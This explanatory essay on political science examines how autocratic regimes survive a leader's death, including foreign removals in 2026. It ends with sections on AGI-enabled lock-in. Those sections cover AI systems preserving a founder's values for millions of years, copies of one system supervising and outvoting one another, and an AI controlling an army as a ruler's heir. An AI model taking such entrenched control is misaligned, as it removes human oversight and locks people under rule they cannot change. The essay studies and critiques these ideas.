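Even personalist regimes usually survive the leader's natural death. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says about 80% do, and that death becomes the main way such leaders leave office once they have ruled for twenty years. Personalist regimes are therefore much more vulnerable to a leader's overthrow than to a natural death, at least in the first year afterward. Insiders who would lose their positions in a power struggle have good reason to agree on a successor.

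Assassination attempts provide a better test of what a leader's death changes, because whether they succeed often depends on luck. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. They found that a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. The effect is large compared with the usual rate of democratisation, but most countries whose autocrats were assassinated did not become democracies.

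This result is compatible with the findings on natural deaths. An assassination can come early in a ruler's tenure and without warning, whereas a long illness gives insiders time to settle the succession. The studies also measured different outcomes, with Jones and Olken looking at moves to democracy and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz at whether the same regime continued.

### Why naming an heir is dangerous

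Supporters of an ageing ruler need to know who will reward them next. If they don't know, each faction has a reason to prepare its own candidate, and perhaps to act before the others do. Naming an heir settles the question, but it also gives discontented insiders someone to gather around, and the heir may not want to wait. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. In 1995, Qatar's crown prince, Hamad bin Khalifa Al Thani, overthrew his father, who was abroad at the time.

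European monarchies gradually found a partial solution in primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that opponents deposed fewer of them under primogeniture than in states where nobles elected the king or a brother inherited. They argue that a son is usually young enough to wait for the throne. A king's brother might be only a few years younger, so he could easily die before inheriting unless he seized power. Under primogeniture, the elite also knew in advance whom to support.

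Few modern autocrats can rely on inheritance, but a constitution can name an office-holder as successor. Anne Meng examined data on 46 African countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that peaceful successions were more likely where the constitution had such a rule. In Kenya, allies of President Jomo Kenyatta tried in 1976 to stop the vice-president, Daniel arap Moi, from automatically taking over if Kenyatta died. They failed, and Moi peacefully succeeded Kenyatta two years later. Rulers may be more willing to adopt succession rules where the elite is already united, so some of the stability could come from that unity instead of the rules. In Uzbekistan, for example, the elite kept the peace even though it ignored the country's succession rule.

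Removing an heir can also be dangerous. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, in November 2017, apparently so that his wife could succeed him. Within weeks the army forced Mugabe out, ending his 37 years in power, but his party continued to govern with Mnangagwa as president.

### What foreign force did in 2026

Foreign intervention accounted for only 5% of the forced exits in Svolik's count, but it removed the leaders of two long-established governments in the first two months of 2026.

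In January, US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and took him to New York to face narco-terrorism charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In late October, she promised that a "revamped" electoral authority would organise new elections, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026), but she set no date. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) quotes her argument that only someone with deep knowledge of the Venezuelan state could lead the process. El Día's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela con nueva autoridad electoral* (2026) reports that she defended her experience within chavismo, the movement that had governed since 1999.

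Foreign force therefore ended Maduro's rule but had not ended the regime by late October. The regime's insiders kept their offices but no longer fully controlled how long they would stay. Under Geddes and colleagues' rules, a promise of elections doesn't end a regime. An opponent has to win and take office, or the ruling group has to change in some other way. That could still happen. RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026) describes a US-backed plan for Rodríguez to declare the presidency vacant in 2027, and an expert in Americas Quarterly's *Can Venezuela's Push for Elections Succeed?* (2026) argues that the transition depends on whether Washington sets a timetable.

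A US-Israeli strike on 28 February killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader since 1989. His son Mojtaba succeeded him about a week later (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). Mojtaba had never held a government position, and the strike had injured him. He stayed out of sight and did not attend his father's main funeral ceremonies. In July, *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that a group of military, religious and civilian figures, not one person, was making the decisions.

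In August the new leader chose Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, to run the council responsible for national security. By December the new leader was consolidating power, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026), though he still communicated only in writing or through deputies. The strike ended one leader's rule but not the regime, since the successor and Rezaei, his main appointee, both came from the existing elite. This fits Levitsky and Way's argument about revolutionary regimes, although only nine months had passed, less than the year Kendall-Taylor and Frantz use as their test.

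Killing or capturing a ruler leaves the party, the army and the police in place. The invasions that ended Pol Pot's rule in 1979 and Saddam Hussein's in 2003 destroyed their regimes because foreign troops took the capital and installed or supervised a new government. Regimes that end by force rarely give way to democracy. In Geddes and colleagues' data, fewer than one in five of those that fell to invasions, coups, uprisings or rebels did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or changes made by insiders.

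### Institutions run by AI

Every solution so far relies on people to continue a regime after its founder dies, and they may want different things than the founder did. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove this limit by preserving a founder's aims in detail and running institutions that pursue them for millions of years.

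A written constitution can't anticipate every situation, so later generations have to interpret it. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a complete mind that could judge new cases, such as an AI system trained to hold the founder's values or an emulation (a working digital copy) of a human brain. Error correction would keep the stored data exact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

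Storing the values perfectly isn't enough, because a working system has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks:

- For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system and tells it only what it needs to know. It can brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer.
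- Systems doing routine work go back to a tested state at frequent intervals.
- Systems that need long experience work under the supervision of others with less, which may not be able to judge every action but could block a catastrophic one.
- Many copies with slightly different backgrounds vote, which removes random changes in their values.

MacAskill compares the first check to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

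Voting works well if the copies go wrong independently. If each of nine copies has a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 0.1%. But if the same experience would mislead all of them, the chance is still 10%. Current AI models tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests that independence would be hard to achieve. A fresh copy also has to learn about the present from someone, and whoever briefs it could influence its answer. Several different briefings would reduce that influence but wouldn't eliminate it if they all came from the same officials.

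As a last resort, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could keep its systems away from ideas that might change their values, even if this meant halting philosophical or technological progress. They think an institution could more likely than not eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. Their argument is about what would be feasible, not what is likely, and it depends on three conditions:

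- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.
- Developers can reliably give AI the aims they intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this.
- The institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time, so that it can stop anyone from building a rival or a weapon that could destroy it.

No government meets any of these conditions. Ordinary autocrats are furthest from meeting the third, as the events in Caracas and Tehran showed. A ruler who stored a thousand copies of an AI adviser could still lose power to a stronger country. MacAskill thinks a single country could use the same methods within its own borders, but its arrangements would last indefinitely only if it later dominated the world or could permanently hold its share of power. He also suggests that countries might protect themselves with treaties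 enforced by AI, if each could verify what the others' systems were built to do.

Handing power to an AI would be a problem even without foreign enemies. If the ruler gave it control of the army while still alive, it would become a very powerful heir. Otherwise, the ruler would have to trust someone else to switch it on after the ruler's death, and that person might prefer to rule. The AI would be easiest to install if the army already consisted of machines that obeyed it, but then the ruler would have depended on it for some time before dying.

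### Rulers who do not die

The other proposed answer is to avoid the need for a successor. MacAskill suggests that technology developed with AGI might stop biological ageing or let a ruler continue as a digital copy. Neither technology exists yet.

Longer lives would matter most to rulers who are already secure, because natural death is one of the main dangers they still face. Suppose a 65-year-old ruler has a 2% chance of losing power to opponents each year. If his yearly risk of dying is 1.7% at first and doubles every eight years, he can expect about 14 more years in power. Without any risk of natural death, he could expect about 50, but he would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century because opponents could still remove him. A typical new ruler would gain very little, since most fall long before old age.

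Life extension could also raise the risk of a coup against a ruler who depends on human allies. In Magaloni's theory, senior officials stay loyal partly because they might one day succeed the ruler, and the princes in Kokkonen and Sundell's study could wait because they expected the king to die first. If the ruler never died, neither group could reach the top by waiting. Junior officials would also have fewer chances of promotion if everyone above them lived indefinitely.

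MacAskill imagines a way around this, in which Stalin makes digital copies of himself and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with them. He argues that such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. The copies would agree about many policies, but they might still come into conflict. Stalin wanted to rule personally and distrusted capable colleagues, so each copy might want to rule and distrust the others. The plan would be safer with copies of someone who cared more about a cause than about being in charge, but such people may be less likely to win absolute power.
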